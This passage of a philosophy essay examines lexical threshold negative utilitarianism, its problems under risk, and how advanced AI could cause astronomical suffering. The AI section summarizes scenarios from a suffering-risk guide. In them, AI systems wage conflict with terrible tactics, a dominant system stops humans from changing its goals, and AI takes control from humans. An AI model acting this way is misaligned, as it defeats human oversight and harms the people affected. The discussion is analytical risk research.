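Knutsson finds the first version too strong. Suppose it is true to degree 0.25 that 100 instances of one bad are at least as bad as 100 instances of a very different bad, and true to degree 0.25 that those are at least as bad as 101 instances of the first. The first version then implies that 100 instances of the first bad are at least as bad as 101 to a degree of at least 0.25, when this should be false. He thinks critics' best option is the product version, restricted to comparisons between different kinds of bad. For the sum version, he constructs a case with three bads in which the first is lexically worse than the third to degree 0.7, but the first is lexically worse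 than the second, and the second than the third, only to degree 0.5. He calls his results "partly good news and partly bad news" for lexical views.

The sum version limits how gradual the change can be, because the degrees at the individual steps must add up to at least the degree for the whole sequence. For it to be completely true that a day at 500 degrees is lexically worse than mild discomfort, at least one of the 45 steps must be lexical to at least degree 1/45, or about 0.02, which is a small concession. One of Vinding's toy models, with 100 steps of degree 0.01 each, just meets the sum requirement. Another, with a degree of 1/10^100 at each step, does not, and would need a still weaker version of transitivity.

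Graded lexicality is the most promising way to avoid a sharp line, but Knutsson doesn't settle what it means for a comparison to be true to degree 0.02. The view also leaves open how someone who has to choose between one extreme agony and a million slightly milder ones should use that number.

### A curve that rises without limit

A supporter of LTNU in the 2025 forum debate proposed another way to soften the jump. The happiness needed to outweigh suffering could rise ever more steeply with intensity and approach infinity at the threshold, so that there is no last finite amount before it becomes infinite. For instance, if the threshold is 1 and suffering of intensity *s* requires *s*/(1 − *s*) units of happiness, then intensity 0.5 requires 1 unit, 0.9 requires 9, 0.99 requires 99, and no amount is enough at 1.

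On this proposal, the radical part of LTNU comes before the threshold, where outweighing some suffering already takes more happy lives than anyone could count. A utilitarian who demanded that much happiness to outweigh an hour of cluster headache would be closer to LTNU than to a utilitarian who would accept one happy month. Critics answered that hardly any utilitarian demands so much, and that nobody had shown why the happiness required should rise with the intensity of suffering in this way. The amount required can grow forever without becoming infinite at any particular intensity, just as the square of a number grows without limit but is finite for every number. The supporter, who had written that growth without limit makes a threshold inevitable, conceded the error.

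The ratios below the threshold are also hard to accept. Suppose that outweighing an hour of cluster headache takes 10^50 times as much happiness as outweighing a trivial pain. There is then room for 50 levels of pain between them, each ten times worse than the last. If the ratio is 10^(10^10), there are ten billion levels. We should then be willing to give everyone on Earth a headache at level 10,000,000,000 to spare one person a headache at level 10,000,000,010, because the second headache is ten billion times worse.

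### Suffering just below the threshold

The curve compares suffering with happiness, so it doesn't help us compare one kind of suffering with another. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* compares a billion people whose suffering is barely not extreme with one person whose suffering is extreme. If extreme suffering is lexically worse, we should prefer the suffering of the billion, or of any larger number. A mugger who threatened to push one person over the threshold could demand that we make a million others suffer just below it, then ten more, and so on, and we would never have a reason to refuse.

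The forum debate produced a harsher case. One future contains 70 years of extreme suffering, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. In the other, the extreme suffering ends an hour sooner, but all those humans and pigs suffer just below the threshold. A lexical view favours the second future. Total utilitarians have to accept some torture in exchange for enormous happiness, but here the lexical view accepts two trillion miserable lives only to avoid one hour of slightly worse suffering.

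Moving the threshold only changes which problem is worse. If the threshold is set at the worst torture imaginable, the suffering just below it is still horrific, and LTNU permits unlimited amounts of it. If it is set at a broken hip, preventing one broken hip takes priority over all the happiness in the world, and LTNU becomes hard to tell apart from the plain negative utilitarianism it was supposed to improve on.

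One response is to let suffering below the threshold add up across people until the total crosses it. The critic objects that when the total is just short of the threshold, one more person stepping on a Lego brick would matter more than joy for billions. Worse, whether an ice cream is worth being poked by a paperclip would depend on whether someone broke a leg 10,000 years ago or three galaxies away, since that suffering would count toward the total.

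Another objection from the forum debate compares two outcomes that contain both suffering and happiness. The first contains the worst suffering that happiness can still outweigh, and enough happiness to outweigh it. The second contains very slightly worse suffering, just over the threshold, and *n* times as much happiness. LTNU favours the first outcome however large *n* is, even if the extra happiness comes from giving long lives to people who would otherwise have died young.

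Supporters can reply that on a curve like the one above there is no worst suffering that happiness can outweigh, just as there is no largest number below 1. But a critic can choose two nearby temperatures of a fire, one causing suffering just below the threshold and the other just above it. The supporter then has to say that the two fires feel very different. A comment on the critic's essay compares the steps down in temperature to starting from 1 and subtracting 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, which never reaches 0.2. That works if the steps shrink, but a critic can keep them the same size. Lowering the fire by a hundredth of a degree each time reaches mild warmth in a finite number of steps.

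Duration raises the same difficulty. If a nanosecond of extreme suffering crosses the threshold, it is worse than any amount of milder pain. If a few seconds are enough, most extreme suffering may occur in small animals such as shrimp, fish and flies, which die quickly and in vast numbers. If the threshold is an hour, one hour-long cluster headache is worse than a million that last five minutes each. The supporter who proposed the curve at first wanted to accept that a nanosecond is enough, but ended up unsure. One complication is that the first nanosecond with a hand on a hot pan may feel different from a nanosecond half an hour later.

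These comparisons, which the supporter called the strongest objections to the view, moved the supporter "nontrivially", though not all the way, towards thinking that the claim about extreme suffering was wrong. The question stayed open because a small physical change near the threshold might make a large difference to how the suffering feels. Whether it does is partly an empirical matter, and nobody in the debate had evidence that it does.

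### What supporters can say

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a similar case in a 2022 draft. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of bliss, and then one person feels the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone suffers for a century from pain just too mild to count as severe. A lexical view with a sharp threshold favours the second outcome. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* offers two answers.

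The first answer redescribes the case using Klocksiem's threshold, so that everyone in the second outcome feels only mild discomfort. Saying that this outcome contains more suffering would then beg the question, because a supporter measures the amount of suffering by how bad it is. But this redescription is possible only if the threshold is as low as Klocksiem's. If the threshold lies at unbearable suffering, everyone in the second outcome endures a century of nearly unbearable pain. The other answer, that lexicality need not begin at a sharp point, is stronger. It removes the comparison that Gustafsson needs, though it brings back the problem of how to choose under graded lexicality.

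Critics also argue that we may deny that discomfort could ever add up to torture only because of scope neglect, the tendency to ignore how many individuals a problem affects. We can't imagine 10^45 days of discomfort. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, points out that the relevant studies ask people to donate to larger or smaller groups with the same problem, so they don't test comparisons between different problems. He adds that someone might think ugly art is bad in itself and yet that no quantity of it is as bad as extreme suffering, and few of us would attribute this view to a failure to imagine enough ugly art.

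The analogy shows that a lexical judgement need not come from scope neglect. It is less helpful against the sequence argument, because discomfort can worsen into agony by small steps, and there is no obvious series of such steps from ugly art to agony.

The best defence of lexical views is that rival views have a similar problem. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* first sets out the problem for lexical views. An awful life can be improved in tiny steps, perhaps by one second of pleasure at a time, until it is barely not worth living. If enough awful lives are worse than any number of the mildest bad lives, and if transitivity, separability and completeness hold, then somewhere in the series a single life is worse than any number of lives that are only one step better.

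A lexicalist who gives up completeness can say that enough of the slightly better lives are merely incomparable with the worse one. But on this view, adding still more of them can never make them worse than that one life. Thornley finds this unlike ordinary incomparability. If a raise can make a job with slightly longer hours incomparable with your present one, a bigger raise can make it better.

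Thornley then runs the same argument against Archimedean views, on which enough good lives are better than any given population and enough bad lives are worse. If we add pain one second at a time to a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows, the life eventually becomes bad. Since any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones, at some point one extra second of pain must make such a difference that a single life without it is better than any number of lives with it. Here, too, one can avoid this conclusion by giving up completeness and saying that some lives are neither good nor bad nor exactly neutral. But on a further plausible assumption, some number of these in-between lives is then not worse than any heaven, however good, and not better than any hell, however bad.

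Thornley concludes that the dilemma for lexical views gives us little reason to prefer Archimedean ones. This is convincing as a point about logic, so critics can't reject LTNU merely because it makes one second decisive. But the lexical break can be more troubling than the Archimedean one. The Archimedean break falls where lives are close to neutral, and preferring one barely good life to a trillion barely bad ones is not a terrible choice. The lexical break can fall among lives that are all dreadful, which implies that we should choose a trillion of them over a single life with one more second of suffering.

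A supporter who finds that too much to accept can adopt a weaker view, on which lexicality holds in practice but not in theory. As the Center for Reducing Suffering describes it, the badness of suffering might rise so much faster than its intensity that one instance of the worst suffering is worse than all the mild suffering that could physically exist in the accessible universe. A large enough amount of mild suffering would still be worse, but that amount could not physically exist. This view can be stated with ordinary numbers and needs no sharp line. It also allows a modest number of slightly milder agonies to outweigh one extreme agony, so the mugger's demands eventually become too high.

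## Ranking risky options and setting priorities among AI risks

LTNU ranks outcomes, but almost every real choice only changes how likely they are. The simplest way to extend the view to such choices is to pick the option with the least expected extreme suffering and let happiness and milder suffering break ties. To find the expected amount, we multiply the extreme suffering in each possible outcome by the outcome's probability and add the results. A 10% chance of one hour of agony then counts the same as a 1% chance of ten hours.

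Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, represents a rule of this kind with pairs of numbers, much like Knutsson's tortures and headaches. A death is (−1, 0), a headache is (0, −1), and we calculate the expected value of each number separately. If three drugs would all cure a dying patient but carry a 20%, a 1% and a 0.000001% risk of a fatal reaction, their expected values are (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the last drug is best. If we gave death a value of minus infinity, all three would come out equal, because even a tiny fraction of infinity is infinite. Supporters of LTNU therefore do better to give torture its own place in the pair than to give it a value of minus infinity.

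The rule breaks the axiom of continuity. Let A be a blissful future, B a mediocre one without extreme suffering, and C a future with torture. Continuity requires some probability *p*, between 0 and 1, at which a gamble with probability *p* of A and otherwise C is exactly as good as B. Under LTNU there is no such *p*, because even at *p* = 0.999999 the gamble carries a one-in-a-million chance of torture, which makes B better.

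The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't refute LTNU, because the theorem assumes continuity, which LTNU violates. The simple rule satisfies the other three axioms: completeness, transitivity, and independence (mixing the same chance of the same third outcome into two options doesn't change which is better). LTNU is therefore coherent under risk, though it is less clear whether anyone could live by it.

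### Huemer's problem

Lexical priority causes problems even for ordinary errands. In an example of Smith's, a friend is getting a headache, and a short drive to get painkillers carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal accident. Most of us would go. But if lives take lexical priority over headaches, the drive is unjustified no matter how many headaches it would relieve. Unless staying at home is riskier, LTNU also rules out driving for pleasure, because a crash can leave someone burning in the wreck.

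Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every lexical view faces this problem and that all the possible answers are bad. If every probability counts, happiness almost never matters, because two options almost never tie on expected extreme suffering. In Thornley's example, someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream should consider taste only after establishing that both flavours lead to exactly the same expected amount of extreme suffering. If only certainties count, the lexical priority almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain.

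A compromise that sets a probability cutoff can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose that enough happiness can justify a risk of torture below 1%, but no amount can justify a higher one. Two independent acts each carry a 0.6% risk and bring enormous benefits, so each is permissible whether or not we do the other. Together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, so doing both is forbidden. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

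We could apply the cutoff to whole sequences of acts instead. Huemer tests this on criminal courts, assuming an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. If the cutoff is 1% and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001%, a million convictions could still include ten innocent people. The ban would then rule out almost any large justice system. And if the sequence includes other people's acts, a risk that a stranger took yesterday can make it wrong for me to drive to the pharmacy today.

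Capping the risk to each individual has a worse result. A cap of 10% forbids an act with a 10.1% chance of torturing one person, but permits dividing ten million people into ten groups, choosing a group at random and torturing everyone in it, because each person faces only a 10% risk.

Huemer's own solution gives up LTNU by assigning every reason a finite weight. If torture that is certain to happen has weight *W*, a probability *p* of torture has weight *p* × *W*, and enough happiness can outweigh either.

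### Ceilings, cutoffs and vague probabilities

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. Ordinary numbers can represent an absolute priority if the value of the lesser good has an upper limit, like the one on happiness that Knutsson described in replying to Ord. Suppose an hour of torture has a value of −1 and no amount of happiness is worth more than 0.01. Happiness then never outweighs certain torture, but it can outweigh a 0.6% risk of torture, which has an expected value of −0.006. Two such risks have a combined expected value of −0.012, which no amount of happiness can outweigh. This is consistent with Huemer's principle, which covers only acts that are right whatever else we do. Once the first act has brought the value of happiness close to its limit, the second is no longer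 right because it can't add enough happiness to outweigh its own risk.

This version satisfies continuity but not separability. If the world already contains enough happiness to bring the total close to the ceiling, more happiness is worth almost nothing, and the pleasure drive is wrong again. The ceiling also makes no difference when the stakes are astronomical, because no amount of happiness can compensate for a choice that adds more than a hundredth of an hour of torture in expectation.

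Another reply is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. Smith credits this idea to Lee-Stronach, whose *Moral priorities under risk* (2017) uses decision theory to defend lexical priorities. With a threshold of one in five million, we can ignore the fatal accident and drive to the pharmacy.

But whether an outcome falls below the probability threshold depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of ten million pills, all painkillers except for one poisoned pill. The chance of handing a friend the poisoned pill is below the threshold. With ten poisoned pills, the chance of poisoning the friend is one in a million, which is above it. Yet if we list each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each falls below the threshold and we can ignore all ten. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes because they are abnormal, rather than because they are improbable.

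If we ignore outcomes below some probability threshold, whether we ignore an s-risk can depend on how we divide up the outcomes. A catastrophe that could come about in a hundred ways might fall below the threshold if we list each way separately, but exceed it if we count them all as one outcome. A threshold high enough to let us ignore everyday risks might also lead us to ignore remote s-risks, which many supporters of LTNU consider most important.

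We could also deny that we have exact probabilities. We may only be able to say that choosing vanilla changes expected extreme suffering by somewhere between a trillionth of an hour less and a trillionth of an hour more. Neither flavour is then clearly better, and we might choose by taste. Vinding (2022) makes a related point in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, that reducing mild suffering is worthwhile when we are wholly uncertain about the effects on extreme suffering. However, a range around zero isn't a tie. A tiny reduction in risk would break a tie, but it may leave two options with vague probabilities as hard to compare as before, so we need a further rule before we can choose by taste. Our probabilities are also vaguest about the distant future, so if vagueness lets us choose ice cream by taste, it may also let us disregard s-risks.

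### Counting every probability

The LTNU supporter who proposed the rising curve in the forum debate accepts Huemer's first option, that every probability counts, though with "slight discomfort". The supporter argues by scaling a gamble up. Suppose ten billion people each take a one-in-ten-billion risk of a lifetime of torture in exchange for a blissful life. The expected result is one tortured life and about ten billion blissful ones. Anyone who rejects that package should also reject the individual gamble. This explains why we can't ignore tiny risks, but the conclusion about ice cream remains just as hard to believe.

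Thornley challenges this position with a sequence of options. The first contains the worst pain that happiness can outweigh, together with enough happiness to outweigh it. Each step to the next option adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability that the pain is very slightly worse, just past the threshold, and makes the happiness a million times greater. Each step seems to be an improvement. After a thousand steps the worse pain is certain, and if each step is an improvement, transitivity implies that happiness outweighs it.

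When the steps are small increases in intensity, a supporter could say that the pain feels very different on the two sides of the threshold. That reply helps less here, because each step changes only a probability, and we can make the steps as small as we like. Someone who counts every probability has to reject the very first step and say that no amount of happiness is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of making one pain slightly worse. This is consistent, but it takes away much of the view's appeal, which was that happiness could outweigh minor harms.

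### Uncertainty about who suffers

In practice we seldom know which beings suffer extremely. Vinding compares helping a billion small beings, each with a 10% probability of being capable of extreme suffering, with helping a million larger ones at 51%. If we rounded the probabilities to 0 and 100%, we would help the larger beings. Multiplying gives 100 million expected sufferers among the small beings and 510,000 among the larger ones, so the small beings come first by a factor of almost 200. (The example assumes that all of them live equally long and suffer at their worst equally often.)

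LTNU is less abrupt in practice than in theory, because a being that seems mildly uncomfortable might be in agony, as with patients who wake during surgery but look unconscious. Apparently mild suffering therefore also counts for something. Vinding adds that ignoring mild suffering might train us to ignore worse suffering. These considerations give no weight to happiness, though, and they make priorities depend on guesses about sentience. If there were 10^20 simple digital minds, even a one-in-a-million probability that they can suffer extremely would give 10^14 expected sufferers. Vinding cautions against relying on expected values alone when the probabilities are unreliable.

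Huemer also objects that a lexical priority would make us spend everything on a narrow range of projects. Vinding answers that the best use of the next dollar may be narrow, but a whole society trying to reduce extreme suffering would need everything from mathematics to competent politics, and would have to move on as it filled each gap. This is a good answer about the variety of work, but a lexical priority still implies that all of it would ultimately serve one aim.

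### How advanced AI could cause s-risks

DiGiovanni's 2023 guide to s-risks for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes several ways advanced AI could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. One is conflict between AI systems with different goals, which might fail to compromise and do terrible things as a tactic, even if none of them wants suffering for its own sake. All sides would regret the result, but DiGiovanni points out that this is also true of wars, and that the known causes of war between rational opponents could apply to AI systems.

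Another route is for a harmful goal to become permanent because the first system able to defeat its rivals also stops humans from changing its goals.

Digital minds could also suffer as a by-product. A civilisation spread across galaxies might use them for computing work, as slaveholders used people, or simulate the evolution of other species in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain. How likely this is depends partly on how hard it is to build useful minds that don't suffer. There is little reason to expect the problem unless this is hard enough that some builders won't make the effort.

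Training could fail in what DiGiovanni calls a near miss, producing a system that almost shares our values. Such a system might have a mistaken idea of happiness and fill the world with misery, whereas a system indifferent to sentient beings has no reason to make them suffer for its own sake. Something similar but harmless happened at OpenAI. Researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible. Systems might also learn vengefulness from human writing, or obey a sadistic ruler.

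These are possible mechanisms rather than forecasts. DiGiovanni acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of s-risks and that most intelligent agents would have aims other than causing suffering. The worst s-risks also seem much less likely than human extinction.

### What the organisations and Knutsson recommend

DiGiovanni doubts that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, reliably reduces s-risks. An aligned system is less likely to start a catastrophic conflict or use suffering minds for its own ends, but it might spread sentient life through space because its users want that, obey a malevolent user, or come close enough to human values for a near miss. The guide instead names technical work on preventing conflict between AI systems as a focus of the Center on Long-Term Risk. This work belongs to a field called cooperative AI, which DiGiovanni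 considers more neglected than alignment. In 2025 Knutsson still described the organisation's work as addressing worst-case risks from AI.

Writers at the Center for Reducing Suffering favour a broader set of measures. Tobias Baumann's work there covers political institutions, international cooperation, moral concern for all sentient beings, and AI safety measures aimed at s-risks. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) concentrates on moral improvement and preventing dangerous conflicts. Moral improvement includes encouraging compassion, caution and contentment, since contented people may feel less need to create vast numbers of new beings. Knutsson also suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences, which relieves suffering now and may deter later wars.

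Knutsson reaches these recommendations without LTNU. He starts from the idea, in the ethics of risk, that it is especially wrong to expose people to great harm without their consent for someone else's pure benefit, meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. We may drive a little too fast to get an injured person to hospital, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. Efforts to fill space with happy beings are troubling in the same way, because if the future goes badly, the people who suffer won't be the ones who would have been happy had it gone well.

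This explains why many people who reject LTNU might still object to gambling with the future. But it doesn't establish how much risk is too much, and critics could reply that preventing extinction also protects people alive now. Knutsson concludes that we should generally limit measures against extinction to those that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it.

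### Whether the priority needs lexicality

In an invented example, option A raises the chance of a flourishing future, worth 1, by one percentage point and leaves s-risk unchanged. Option B reduces the chance of an s-risk future by one in a billion. Under the simple LTNU rule, B is better, even if A made the flourishing future certain or a trillion times more valuable.

Now give the s-risk future a finite disvalue, *w*. Option A is worth 0.01 and option B is worth *w* / 1,000,000,000, so B is better only if *w* exceeds ten million. The answer changes quickly if B is more effective:

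| Reduction in the chance of the s-risk future | B is better than A if *w* exceeds |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | 10,000,000 |
| One in a million | 10,000 |
| One in 10,000 | 100 |
| One in 100 | 1 |

In the last row, even a classical utilitarian would choose B if the bad future were worse than the good one is good. One rough guess from a forum discussion is that people should focus on preventing suffering if they give extreme suffering about 100 times the weight of extreme happiness, or 1,000 times to be cautious. Tomasik's factor of more than a million is far above both. Lexicality changes the choice only when the reduction in risk is minute or the alternative is enormously valuable.

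Practical arguments also support this priority. DiGiovanni takes two from Althaus and Gloor. The first is that few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities may still be open. The second is that a utopia needs many things to go right, while massive suffering may have simpler causes that we can block. A third argument, from Gloor, is that the worst futures contain so much more suffering than typical ones that moving from the worst future to a typical one would prevent far more suffering than moving from a typical future to one without suffering. These arguments depend on facts about the future that nobody knows well, and the low probability of the worst outcomes counts against them.

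Vinding also describes "lexicality in expectation". Someone who thinks mild suffering could in theory outweigh extreme suffering may still expect so much extreme suffering in the future that no physically possible amount of mild suffering would be worse. That person might be 99.9% sure of this, and so give extreme suffering more priority in practice than someone who accepts LTNU with serious doubts. But this view only compares extreme suffering with mild suffering, so to choose between A and B we would still need to know how much happiness makes up for the suffering.

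### Acting without knowing the effects

It can be hard to tell whether an intervention, such as alignment research, lowers s-risk at all. Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. DiGiovanni suggests looking for states that would persist once the world entered them, such as the rule of an AI system with fixed goals, because we then need to predict only which state the world will enter. We could also help later generations, who will know more, prevent s-risks themselves. Both approaches reduce the problem, but we still have to judge which states are dangerous and what will help.

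The simple rule looks especially fragile when we are unsure whether an option would raise or lower the risk. Suppose instead that option B has a 51% chance of lowering the s-risk by one in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is now two in a hundred billion. On the finite view, *w* must exceed 500 million for B to be better. Under the simple rule B is still better, but it would become worse if new evidence shifted the 51% to 49%, whatever happened to A, so the choice would depend entirely on the number we know least about.

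Suffering-focused people have reason to cooperate with those who work to prevent extinction. DiGiovanni imagines one group lobbying against space exploration to reduce s-risks while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted money they could have spent on a shared goal. Preventing great-power wars, improving political institutions and some AI safety work would serve both groups. Some people add that humanity should survive so it can reflect on its values and correct its mistakes. DiGiovanni replies that survival doesn't guarantee this, since settlers spread across space might be unable to coordinate, and AI systems might take control from humans who are still alive.

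Cooperation is harder over projects that make extinction less likely but large-scale space settlement more likely. A supporter of LTNU may expect such a project to increase extreme suffering, while a partner may see settlement as the main reason for preventing extinction. They could still agree to put safeguards for digital minds and against AI conflict in place before settlement begins.
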